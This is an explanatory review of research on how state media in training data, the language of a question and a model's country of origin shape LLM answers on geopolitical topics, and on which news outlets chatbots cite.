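These audits all compare two answers, and in most of them the second answer is in English. flyingpenguin's *State Media Control Influences LLMs*, a blog post, objects that American institutions have shaped English-language text in much the same way. If English text is unfairly hostile to China's government, some of the gap between a model's Chinese and English answers comes from bias in the English text.

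Waight and colleagues had partly anticipated this by repeating the 37-country audit on a random 30% of the questions, with Chinese and then Spanish in place of English. The results were consistent, except for Claude Sonnet in the comparison with Chinese.

This deals with part of the objection, because if English text were equally harsh about every foreign government, Norway's figure would rise along with Turkmenistan's and the difference between them would remain. English text could produce the trend by itself only if it were especially unfair to countries with an unfree press. That is possible, since American newspapers often criticise the governments of such countries, and Spanish-language newspapers may well share their outlook. Chinese is a better check because China's media rarely criticise the government of Turkmenistan. The trend held in that comparison for three of the four models,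 so a bias in English text is unlikely to explain all of it.

A figure of 75% for China means that the Chinese answer is usually friendlier than the English one. The Chinese answer could be too kind, the English one too harsh, or both. The check doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, because each of the three comparison languages has its own press, with its own idea of what is normal.

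In July 2026, NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, ran a small test of 11 chatbots using ten false claims that favour China. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. This suggests that the Mandarin answers were less accurate as well as friendlier to China. But because all ten claims favoured China, the test can't show whether the chatbots repeat false claims against China more often in English.

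### State outlets in 114 languages

Waight and colleagues examined training data in only one language. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published WorldStateMedia, a collection of 118 million articles by state outlets from 136 countries. They looked up the web addresses of outlets listed by the State Media Monitor and extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training datasets that also come from Common Crawl. The crawler saved some pages more than once, so only about 58 million of the articles are distinct.

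The table gives state media's share of all pages in selected languages, and how much of that share comes from outlets under a government's editorial control. Some outlets have no label, so the rest of the state media share isn't always from independent outlets.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Of which controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
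| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Serbian (Cyrillic script) | 5.1% | 99.9% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Hungarian | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

State media's share of online text is largest in languages where little else is online. Russia's outlets publish far more than Belarus's, but the Russian-language web is so big that they make up little of it. A high share isn't necessarily a sign of state control. The share in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, is nearly the same as in Belarusian, and all of it comes from independent public broadcasters.

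The figures include state outlets from any country, so the one for Uyghur doesn't measure Beijing's share. In Hausa, for example, 97% of the state-media pages come from independent outlets, even though most Hausa speakers live in Nigeria and Niger and all of the Nigerian state outlets in the data are controlled. Those pages presumably come from foreign broadcasters with Hausa services, such as the BBC and Germany's Deutsche Welle. Editors in London and Bonn may therefore have considerable influence on what a model says about northern Nigeria when it answers in Hausa.

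The Serbian data suggest the opposite. Nearly all of the state-media text is controlled, but the count excludes private channels like N1, so it can't show whether critical reporting balances the controlled text.

The Chinese figure of 0.2% is lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, but the two teams used different datasets and counted different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied wording wherever it appeared. Most of that wording appeared on other sites, so the shares in the table probably understate how much state text is in a model's training data, at least for countries where official wording spreads as it does in China.

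### What happens when publishers block crawlers

In the English data, controlled outlets supplied 39% of all state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. It would be easy to read this as a flood of propaganda, but the figures are shares of state media only. State media as a whole made up 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, with a peak of about 0.6% in early 2017. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives each group's share of all English pages:

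| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of English pages grew only slightly between the two dates, while independent outlets almost disappeared.

Li and colleagues identify two abrupt changes. In 2016, pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while those from independent outlets held steady. In 2024, pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while those from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the second change to publishers opting out of web crawlers. A website can include a file listing the pages crawlers should skip, and Common Crawl follows these instructions.

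Publishers have good reasons to block crawlers. Waight and colleagues point out that major news organisations such as the New York Times are suing to stop AI companies from using their work without payment. State outlets depend less on subscriptions and often have no paywall because their governments want people to read them. Together, the publishers' decisions to block crawlers leave a public archive in which governments' own outlets are easier to find than independent broadcasters.

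This may affect some developers more than others. Some large companies pay newspapers for their archives, so their training data may be better balanced than the public crawls. A university or start-up that trains on FineWeb gets only what the crawler was allowed to collect.

The labels also affect the result. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, so Voice of America and its sister broadcasters count as controlled throughout. This gives the United States about 9 million controlled pages in the English data, more than Russia's 8.3 million. But the rise doesn't depend on this, because controlled outlets still go from 33% to 82% with the 2022 labels.

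Even at its peak, state media made up less than 1% of English pages, which is a reason to doubt that it much affects what models say in English. Li and colleagues reply that news would be a better comparison than all web pages, most of which have nothing to do with politics, though they didn't calculate state media's share of news. The Chinese data support their point, since state wording was much more common on pages about leaders and institutions than on the average page. In English, however, private newspapers and broadcasters also write a great deal about politics, so state media is likely to have the most effect on subjects those outlets rarely cover.

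### How Russian and Ukrainian outlets describe Crimea

To see what a model learns from such text, Li and colleagues compared controlled outlets from Russia and Ukraine, which have been in conflict over Crimea since Russia seized it in 2014. They had language models extract factual statements from 269,001 articles, then grouped the statements by topic.

Russian outlets published 215,984 of the English-language articles, and Ukrainian outlets published 4,066. The Russian outlets covered the whole world, including Edward Snowden's asylum and the Libyan civil war, while the Ukrainian outlets wrote mostly about Ukraine. On most topics concerning Crimea, between 95% and 99% of the English statements came from the Russian side. The balance was much more even in the Russian and Ukrainian languages, where Ukrainian outlets supplied most of the statements about the Mejlis, the assembly of the Crimean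 Tatars.

Russian and Ukrainian outlets often reported the same event in incompatible words. One Russian statement says Crimea "rejoined" Russia, and a Ukrainian one says Russia "annexed" it. On the 2014 referendum, Russian outlets gave the turnout and the official result of about 97% in favour, while Ukrainian ones stressed that the Russian military was present.

The researchers also used a method similar to twenty questions, in which a program classifies an article as Russian or Ukrainian through a series of yes-or-no questions. At each step, the program selects the question expected to leave the least uncertainty. For 94% of the articles, it used the question of whether the text describes Crimea as part of Russia. A model that has to state Crimea's status in one sentence can therefore hardly avoid sounding like one side or the other.

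The comparison covers only controlled outlets. In the Ukrainian case, this excludes most of the non-English state-media pages, because about three quarters of them come from independent outlets. It also excludes the private press, which has written a great deal about Crimea in English, so a model's English answers won't simply reflect the 50-to-1 ratio.

### Letting models search state media

State media can also reach a model after training, through retrieval. Li and colleagues tested this with BorderLines, a dataset some of them had created earlier. Its 720 questions ask which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it. A model is inconsistent if it names Russia when asked about Crimea in Russian but Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian.

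The test also measures whether a model's answers favour whichever country it is speaking the language of. Let C be how often the answer agrees with Wikipedia when the question is in the language of the country that controls the territory, and N the average for the languages of the other claimants:

bias = (C − N) / N

If the model agrees with Wikipedia 90% of the time in the controlling country's language and 60% of the time in other languages, the bias is 50%. A bias above 100% means it agrees more than twice as often in the controlling country's language.

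The researchers gave the models articles to read before they answered. In one setup, the models got only Russian state media articles for a question in Russian, and only Ukrainian state media articles for a question in Ukrainian. In the other, the articles for every question came from a pool of all the claimants' state media. The researchers tested each setup with the outlets' English articles and with those in the outlets' own languages.

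When a model read only one country's outlets, its answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with English articles, where the bias rose above 100% for two of the four models. It is a little surprising that even questions in Arabic got more one-sided answers when the model read a government's English articles than when it read its Arabic ones. Governments may argue their claims harder when writing for foreigners, or models may be more easily swayed by English text, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

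Pooling the outlets made every model less biased and more consistent across languages, but it also led to the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. Across all the arrangements, reading state media lowered that agreement in 8 of 16 cases and raised it in 2, while reading Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8.

Li and colleagues call agreement with Wikipedia "factuality", which is too strong a term for territorial disputes. Wikipedia can reliably report who governs a territory, but whom it belongs to is often disputed. The comparison also favours Wikipedia, because a model that has just read Wikipedia is more likely to agree with it. A drop in the score therefore shows that the model moved away from Wikipedia's answer, which is only sometimes a mistake.

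The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024. The researchers chose them to match an earlier study and left tests of newer models to others. Newer models may be better at identifying when an article on a border dispute comes from one of the governments involved. But they also search the web far more often, which gives state outlets more chances to influence an answer.

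## Do answers change with the language of the question or the model's country of origin?

If DeepSeek praises China's government to a user who wrote in Chinese, the cause could be the language or the developer. A language effect is a difference between one model's answers to the same question in two languages. An origin effect is a difference between the answers that models from different countries give to the same question in the same language. A user in Belgrade can avoid a language effect by asking in English, but can avoid an origin effect only by switching to another company's model.

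### One war in 112 languages

The widest test of language so far is *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), by the Oxford researcher Maxim Chupilkin. He had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash score twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. The statements form ten pairs, each with one statement from the Russian side and one from the Ukrainian side. In one pair, the first statement is that NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war, and the second is that Russia's expansionist foreign policy does. Each model scored every statement ten times in every language, for a total of 67,200 scores.

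Chupilkin turned these into a balance for each language:

balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones

The scale runs from −100 to 100. A model that gave the Russian side an average of 20 and the Ukrainian side 90 would have a balance of −70. Because the balance is one average minus the other, a model that agrees with everything gets a zero and doesn't look biased.

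| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

The balance was negative in both Ukrainian and Sango, the two extremes, so it was negative in all 112 languages. Even answers to questions asked in Russian agree more with Ukraine's side than with Russia's. When Chupilkin calls a language "Russia-leaning", he means that answers in it lean towards Ukraine less than answers in other languages do.

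He then gave each country the average balance of its official languages and compared these averages with three outside measures. In countries with a relatively Russia-leaning balance, the public tended to view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). These countries also tended to give Ukraine less support in six United Nations votes (0.38 across 183 countries). Among 41 donor countries, those with a more pro-Ukrainian balance tended to have given more aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71). Squaring these correlations shows that the language balance shares about half of its variation with aid but only 15% with the UN votes.

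The pattern doesn't depend on any single pair of statements, and the three models ranked the countries in a broadly similar order. But most differences between countries are small. The standard deviation is 4.7 points, compared with the 25.5-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian.

### Do answers drift to the middle?

Poor understanding of a language could also explain some of this. A model that barely understands a statement will probably give it a middling score, and if it gave every statement 50, its balance would be zero. Since all the balances are negative, the balance for a language that the models handle badly would move towards zero, which would look like a lean towards Russia.

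This is most likely to happen in Sango, which has very little text online. The Central African Republic has the most Russia-leaning score of any country, −38.25, and Chupilkin points to its military ties with Russia. But its official languages are Sango and French, and if its score is the average of the two, French must score about −49, close to the average for all countries. Sango alone would then account for the country's position. The Maldives and Laos, whose languages are also scarce online, rank near the Russia-leaning end too. The Maldives voted to condemn the invasion in March 2022, so its position is more consistent with the models' poor language skills than with its politics.

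Drift can't explain the whole pattern. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia have small languages but rank just after Ukraine at the pro-Ukrainian end. Russian and Mandarin are among the languages that models handle best, yet both score closer to zero than Swedish. The correlation with aid is also the strongest of the three, and it covers mostly rich donors whose languages are well represented online.

Chupilkin's study doesn't rule out drift towards 50, because he didn't test how well the models handle each language, and only software checked the translations. He could have controlled for this by adding statements that nobody disputes. If agreement with those also fell towards 50 in Sango, the models' weak Sango would be the cause. Drift is a realistic concern, since a comparison of English and Swahili on a test of stereotypes found that Gemini's share of neutral answers doubled in Swahili. Drift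 probably explains much of the result at the Sango end of the scale, but little of the gap between Russian and Ukrainian.

Even a perfectly translated questionnaire is partly a different questionnaire. For this reason, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which compared five models in three languages, warns against reading its estimates as a pure causal effect of language.

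### Death tolls and judgments

Chupilkin's statements mix facts with values, so we can't tell from his scores whether any answer was wrong. In a study published in the *Journal of Peace Research* in 2025, Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel asked ChatGPT a question with a right answer, which was how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They asked in Hebrew and Arabic about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and in Turkish and Kurdish about the Turkish–Kurdish one. In their 2023 preprint, which used GPT-3.5, the estimates were about 34% (±11 percentage points) lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked.

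Turkish has far more text online than Kurdish, but Hebrew has less than Arabic, so the amount of text can't explain the lower numbers in both attackers' languages. GPT-3.5 is an old model, though, and it often made up figures. A current model that looks up an airstrike would probably do better, unless its search returns only one side's press.

Newer models may get the facts right and still judge them differently. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2, once in Russian and once in Ukrainian, to analyze a statement that Ukrainian civic groups issued in May 2019, shortly after Volodymyr Zelensky became president. The statement set out "red lines" that the new government should not cross. Both answers correctly identified the date, the kind of people who signed and Zelensky's 73% of the vote.

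The Russian and Ukrainian answers differed on what the groups were doing. In Russian, ChatGPT called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision", and described the document as a manifesto that limited the sovereignty of an elected government. In Ukrainian, it called them a professional civic elite and "watchdogs", and described the document as a classic example of citizens restraining those in power. Smirnov matches the Russian answer to themes in Russian state media and the Ukrainian one to Western political science, and treats neither as neutral.

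The study used one document and one conversation in each language, so it gives no effect size. Two conversations in Russian would also have differed from each other, and Smirnov acknowledges that some of the contrast may be chance. But the study shows how a slant can appear in ordinary prose, even though a fact-checker would have found little to correct in either answer.

Models also differ from one another when the language stays the same. In *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) compared several models in English. They gave the models neutral descriptions of events in the war, then measured whether the output was closer in meaning to Russian-oriented or Ukrainian-oriented texts from news outlets and the messaging service Telegram. Each model had its own lean, which persisted when the prompt changed and which standard tests of factual accuracy did not detect. Since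 the language was constant, something about the models themselves must account for the differences. Closeness in meaning can't be converted into points on Chupilkin's scale, though, and an accurate answer may happen to resemble one side's reporting.

### Models from different countries

For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked a range of models to describe a large number of political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then analysed the moral judgments in the descriptions. The judgments differed between models from different regions, and also between the answers of a single model in different languages. American models differed significantly among themselves over progressive values, so knowing that a model is American doesn't fully reveal its politics.

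The paper's title overstates the evidence. Chinese and American companies collect different text, employ different raters and obey different laws. Any of these could produce a regional difference, even if no one at the company holds the views that appear in its model's answers.

Models also don't always side with their own country. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) uses 109 disputed historical events, such as the First Opium War, with one statement from each of two countries involved. A model could choose either statement, call both equally correct or reject both. The table shows the models' choices for events that involved the United States and China.

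| Model (country) | US view | Chinese view | Both correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31% | 21% | 38% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 29% | 24% | 43% | 5% |

The Chinese model and one of the American models gave nearly the same answers, while the other American model resembled the Russian one, GigaChat. GigaChat also preferred the American view to the Soviet one 64% of the time, which would be unexpected if models simply favored their own countries. But the example prompt from Salnikov and colleagues is in English, so the language could have pulled GigaChat towards the American view. Checking this would require asking GigaChat the same questions in Russian.

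The percentages are also less reliable than they look. Only 14 events involved the United States and China, and each model answered three times per event. The researchers took most events from Wikipedia and used other language models to help write some of the national viewpoints, which may have presented one side's case better than the other's. All four models are now old.

When a further experiment with the same events stated which country held each view, GigaChat's preference for the American side fell from 71% to 14%, and it mostly called both views correct. GPT-4o-mini still chose the American view 71% of the time. Naming the countries seems to have made GigaChat less favorable to the American arguments, or at least more cautious. Telling the models to be unbiased changed little, but telling them to answer as a Chinese patriot made all four choose China's view at least 93% of the time.

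In *Geopolitical Parallax*, Yavuz, Kabir and Özkan (2025) studied how models assess news rather than how they answer questions. They used embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on these numbers to predict how people had rated 658 news articles for qualities such as fluency and subjectivity. They then applied the classifiers to new articles about Palestine, the United States and China.

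The classifiers built on Western models rated the Palestine articles about 11 points more likely to be subjective than those built on Chinese models did. This could matter for a search system that ranks news by quality. But another language model wrote the articles and was instructed to make some of them harmful, so they weren't a sample of any country's press. The Chinese group also includes two models from Jina AI, which is based in Berlin.

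The researchers also report that Chinese models rated coverage of the United States about nine points lower for quality than Western models rated coverage of China. But the two groups rated different articles, and those about the United States may have been worse, so the gap isn't reliable evidence that a model's origin affects its ratings. The Palestine comparison is sounder because both groups rated the same texts.

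### Changing only the author's nationality

A much cleaner design keeps the text the same and changes only the stated author. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, published in *Science Advances* in November 2025, Germani and Spitale had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 subjects. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and the French company Mistral's model. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times under different conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The models were told either nothing about the author or that the author was "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, or an AI model.

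With no author named, the models agreed with one another's statements more than 90% of the time on average. Agreement fell in all four when the researchers attributed the same statements to a person from China. The drop was largest for DeepSeek, the one Chinese model, at about 6 percentage points overall. On international relations it was much larger for some models:

| Model | Change in agreement on international relations when the author is "a person from China" |
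|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (could be chance) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

The wording of each statement stayed the same, so only the label can have caused the change. Few other studies of bias in models provide such strong evidence of a cause.

The likely reason is that the statements didn't match what someone from the author's country would be expected to say, rather than plain distrust of Chinese people. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when the author was from China, because a Chinese person would be expected to support Beijing's position. It gave a defence of press freedom 95% from "a person" but 20% from a Chinese author, citing China's state-controlled media. Similarly, Grok 2 gave a case for universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and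 0% from an American, because the proposal doesn't match the American system.

Germani and Spitale conclude that the models associate people with their government's views and rate a statement lower when it doesn't fit. If they are right, this is especially bad for dissidents. A model that did the same with news would rate a Chinese journalist's criticism of censorship as less trustworthy than the same words from an unidentified writer. It would also treat the government's position as public opinion, which Serbia's protests showed to be a mistake.

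The experiment named people rather than news outlets, and it measured agreement, which differs from trust in a factual report. Post-training may also have changed a lot since these models came out. The size of the drop in a current model is unknown, and so is whether "according to N1" would have a similar effect to "a person from Serbia".

Germani and Spitale also argue that the high agreement without labels makes it premature to talk of national ideologies in AI. That seems too strong, because the models had written the statements themselves, and language models tend to write things that few people would object to. On Taiwan, where the statements were less bland, DeepSeek's agreement was 92% with its own statements and 56% with Grok 2's.

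### Testing language and origin together

A study must vary both the language of the question and the model's country of origin to show which matters more. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), since revised to include newer models, asked five Chinese, five American and one French model about seven disputes between the United States and China. It asked every question in English and Mandarin and collected 19,712 answers.

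The researchers also accounted for some models' tendency to agree with whatever they read, which spoils many tests of opinion. One question was whether an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. The researchers then swapped "preserve" and "undermine" and asked again. A model that agrees both times has no consistent position, and its two scores cancel out. Mistral's model agreed most readily and scored as neutral.

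On a scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US), the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American ones +0.12, a gap of 0.87. Switching from English to Mandarin moved all 11 models' answers towards China, by 0.84 on average. Origin accounted for 9.1% of the variation in the answers, language for 8.8% and the subject for 9.2%. The effects of origin and language mostly add together. If every model shifted by the average amount, a typical American model asked in Mandarin and a typical Chinese model asked in English would both score about −0.3.

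When the test was repeated in Portuguese, answers moved by only 0.12, so the shift in Mandarin doesn't happen in every language other than English. This only slightly eases the doubt about Chupilkin's results, because that doubt is about languages models handle badly, and they handle Portuguese well.

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tested four models on tasks closer to ordinary use: writing letters, reports and plots for novels, in English and Chinese, about 60 issues from American and Chinese news. Each model received 36,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each text supported the issue, criticised it or stayed neutral. The table shows the percentage of supportive texts minus the percentage of critical ones.

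| Model | Issues about China: English | Issues about China: Chinese | Issues about the US: English | Issues about the US: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen-3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

On issues about China, every model was much more positive in Chinese, and three of the four went from leaning critical to leaning supportive. The shift was smaller on issues about the United States, where the American models became slightly more positive in Chinese and the Chinese models became more negative. The figures for U.S. issues are harder to interpret because some of those issues aren't about supporting the United States. For example, a text in favour of stronger ties between China and Russia "in opposition to the U.S." counts as positive.

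Lim and Röttger compared how much the mix of supportive, neutral and critical texts differed between languages and between groups of models of different origin. The difference was about a fifth larger between languages (0.066) than between groups of models (0.056). Language mattered more for many issues about China, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, while origin mattered more for several about the United States, such as its influence in Latin America.

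An older comparison, *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), found that language had the most influence on neutral questions, but the model's origin mattered more in disputes, especially those involving the developer's own country. It used GPT-4, Llama 3, China's Qwen1.5 and models from Korea and Japan. The Korean and Japanese developers built their models on foreign ones, so the national labels are only partly accurate.

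On Taiwan, even the direction of the language effect is in dispute. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models and found that 15 changed their position between Chinese and English. The Chinese models supported Taiwan's sovereignty less in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what Guey and colleagues would predict. DeepSeek scored 5 out of 10 in Chinese and 1 in English. Qwen's and Kimi's scores differed by only one point between the languages, which could easily be chance, but DeepSeek's gap is harder to explain that way. One possible reason for the higher scores in Chinese is that Taiwan's free press also writes in Chinese. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and has a stake in what counts as a good answer, though this wouldn't explain why a model did better in one language than in the other.

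These studies don't show that either factor matters more in general. On disputes between China and the United States, the two effects are about the same size, and which is larger depends on the subject. The language effect is better established because researchers can put the same question to the same model in different languages and change almost nothing else, but they can't change only a model's country of origin. Each developer in these studies usually contributes one model, so researchers can't separate an origin effect from the company's choices about data, size and training. With five Chinese and five American models, one unusual company can shift its country's average.

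### Where the developer's country comes in

Some developers publish the weights of both a base model, which has only been through pretraining, and a chat model, which has also been through post-training. Comparing the two shows at which stage a lean appears. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, made this comparison for models from seven companies. In six cases, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region. The clearest case was Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The base version was about as likely to favour China as not, while the odds that the chat version would favour China were roughly 18 to 1.

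This seems to contradict Waight and colleagues, who traced friendliness towards China to pretraining text. Both findings can be right if they concern different effects. Pretraining text can explain why an American model is more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, while post-training better explains why Chinese and American models differ in the same language. Bladon and Bent's title attributes the difference to "the humans", but their comparison shows only that it arises in post-training, not what causes it. Post-training also includes answers written by other models, and in China it has to prepare a model for the government's test questions.

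The effect of a model's country of origin can also depend on the language of the question. After post-training, the French company Mistral's model favoured France only when the researchers asked in French, so testing it only in English would have missed this preference.

The language of a question can also affect which country a model assumes it is about, for example when someone asks how much notice a landlord must give without saying where they live. Researchers asked seven American and Chinese models 60 questions that didn't name a country. When the questions were in Chinese, both the American and the Chinese models mostly answered for China. When the questions were in English, the models answered for the United States, compared several countries or gave general answers.

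Almost all the studies that separate the effect of the question's language from that of the model's origin concern China and the United States, which build most of the leading models. Serbia and Hungary have no widely used model of their own, so a Serb or a Hungarian who asks about the protests in Novi Sad will almost certainly be using a foreign one. Their own country's press is therefore more likely to affect the answer through the language of the question than through the model's developer.

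## Whose news outlets do chatbots cite?

When a chatbot searches the web for news about Novi Sad, its answer depends partly on which newspapers the search finds. Researchers can study these sources more easily than training data because most chatbots link to them.

Early audits found that chatbots cited mostly British and American outlets. According to the review in Yang's *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), one audit found that Microsoft's Copilot relied heavily on English-language sources from those two countries, whatever the language of the question. Another found that American commercial and news sites dominated the sources of ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity. An ordinary search engine might have returned the same links, though, so these findings don't prove that chatbots neglect other countries' journalism.

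### Latin American news

In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with search engines. They turned 1,901 events in nine countries from April and May 2025 into questions, and put each question to Google, Bing, Yahoo and four language models with web search. They varied the language of the question and the user's apparent location, then calculated what share of the news outlets in each response came from the country where the event happened.

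For local users, who asked in their own language from their own country, the search engines returned 41.3% domestic news, and all four models returned less. The table shows the gap between each model and the average search engine, in percentage points.

| Model | Local user | In the country, asking in English | In the US, asking in the local language | In the US, asking in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
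| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 | +5.9 | +1.5 (could be chance) | +3.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 | +1.0 (could be chance) | −4.1 | −0.4 (could be chance) |
| Grok 3 | −9.5 | −7.6 | +2.1 | −2.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 | −3.7 | −1.5 | +1.8 |

Only local users consistently saw less domestic news when they switched from a search engine to a model, and they are the people most likely to need it. But most of the imbalance already existed in search, where almost 59% of the news outlets shown to these users were foreign. The models raised that share by a few percentage points.

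A country's domestic share roughly followed the number of websites registered under its national domain, such as .br for Brazil. Only Brazil and Argentina averaged above 50% on every system.

The 41.3% may understate how much local reporting people can find, because 771 of the events involved more than one country. One question, for example, was about a US Air Force veteran whom Venezuela had released. The first six sources Grok cited included Fox News and the New York Times but no Venezuelan outlet, and American outlets had an obvious interest in the story. Events like this don't explain the gap between models and search engines, since both got the same questions. GPT's gap may be smaller partly because the researchers could see only the pages it cited, while they counted every page the other models retrieved. All four models are small or old by now.

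Grok gave local users less local news than Google did, but a wider variety of outlets. The sources in its responses overlapped about as much as if it had drawn evenly on 148 outlets across the region. The equivalent figure was 77 for Google and 34 for GPT.

### An Australian test of Copilot

In 2024 Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney collected 434 news summaries that Copilot produced for a user in Australia in response to seven prompts it had recommended. Only about a fifth linked to any Australian media, and three of the prompts never produced an Australian source, according to the University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026). *Australian journalism ‘sidelined’ in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows* (Meade, 2026) reports that the foreign sources included CNN and the BBC, and that the Australian links usually went to large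 organisations such as Nine and the ABC.

These figures are weaker evidence than the Latin American ones. Copilot's prompts included "what are the top global news stories today", and an Australian who asks for global news should expect much of it to come from abroad. Koskie also didn't compare Copilot with a search engine. The prompts still matter because Microsoft chose them, so a user who clicks on the suggestions gets mostly foreign news without having asked about another country. In Information Age's *How AI is reshaping Australian news*, Koskie said that preliminary work on other models was giving very similar results.

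### Asking in the local language

The language of a question strongly affects which health authorities Google cites. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, collected 1,920 AI summaries that Google and its Chinese rival Baidu showed above their search results in response to health questions. In four Asian countries, they asked Google the same questions in English and in the main native language, and measured the share of citations that went to local sources.

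| Country | Asked in English | Asked in the native language |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% |
| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% |

A Malaysian who searches in English therefore gets mostly foreign medical authorities, even though Google detects that the search comes from Malaysia. The local share of sources for English searches was higher in Australia (48%) and Britain (41%), but it was only 2.3% in India and 0.2% in Nigeria. The Indian and Nigerian figures are probably too low, because Zha and Chang identified local sources by national web addresses, which would exclude an Indian hospital with a .com address.

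Both companies also cited their own services. YouTube, which Google's parent company owns, was the most cited site in the United States, ahead of the Centers for Disease Control and the World Health Organization. Baidu cited an independent medical site most, followed by several of its own services.

### Hindi questions and English sources

Asking in the local language doesn't always bring up the local press. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots in February 2026 on news only hours old. Every day for two weeks, they took articles from six BBC services and had a model write 25 multiple-choice questions for each service, 2,100 in all. The chatbots answered 79% of the questions correctly in Hindi and 89% to 91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi.

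The chatbots read Hindi well enough, but their searches often missed the relevant Hindi article and returned an English one on the same subject. English Wikipedia was narrowly the most cited site for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations. The three most cited Indian outlets had 6.8% between them, but two of them, the Hindustan Times and India Today, publish mainly in English. The only Hindi one, Aaj Tak, had 2.2%. Similarly, for Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the Guardian together received more than twice as many citations as the most cited Russian-language outlet.

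One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language shipping sites give 10% to 12%, and a chatbot that answered 10% got no credit. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong" because the chatbot accurately reports a source that differs from the article behind the question. The two figures may count different groups of sailors. The test treats the BBC article as correct, so it partly measures agreement with the Hindi service of a British broadcaster.

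Using BBC articles also favours chatbots that can read the BBC. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, compared with 6.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, 4.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.2% for GPT-5, and zero for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. The BBC tells AI crawlers not to access its site and has threatened Perplexity with legal action, so a company that complies will cite it less. Grok has no publicly known agreement with the BBC, and Suzgun and colleagues think it may crawl more freely. Access to the BBC wasn't essential, because Claude answered 90% of the questions correctly without citing it.

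Grok cited the BBC between 7.9 and 9.2 times a day in each of the other five languages but only 2.1 times a day in Hindi. Hindi pages were probably harder for its search to find. Permission can't explain the drop, since Grok was evidently able to read the BBC.

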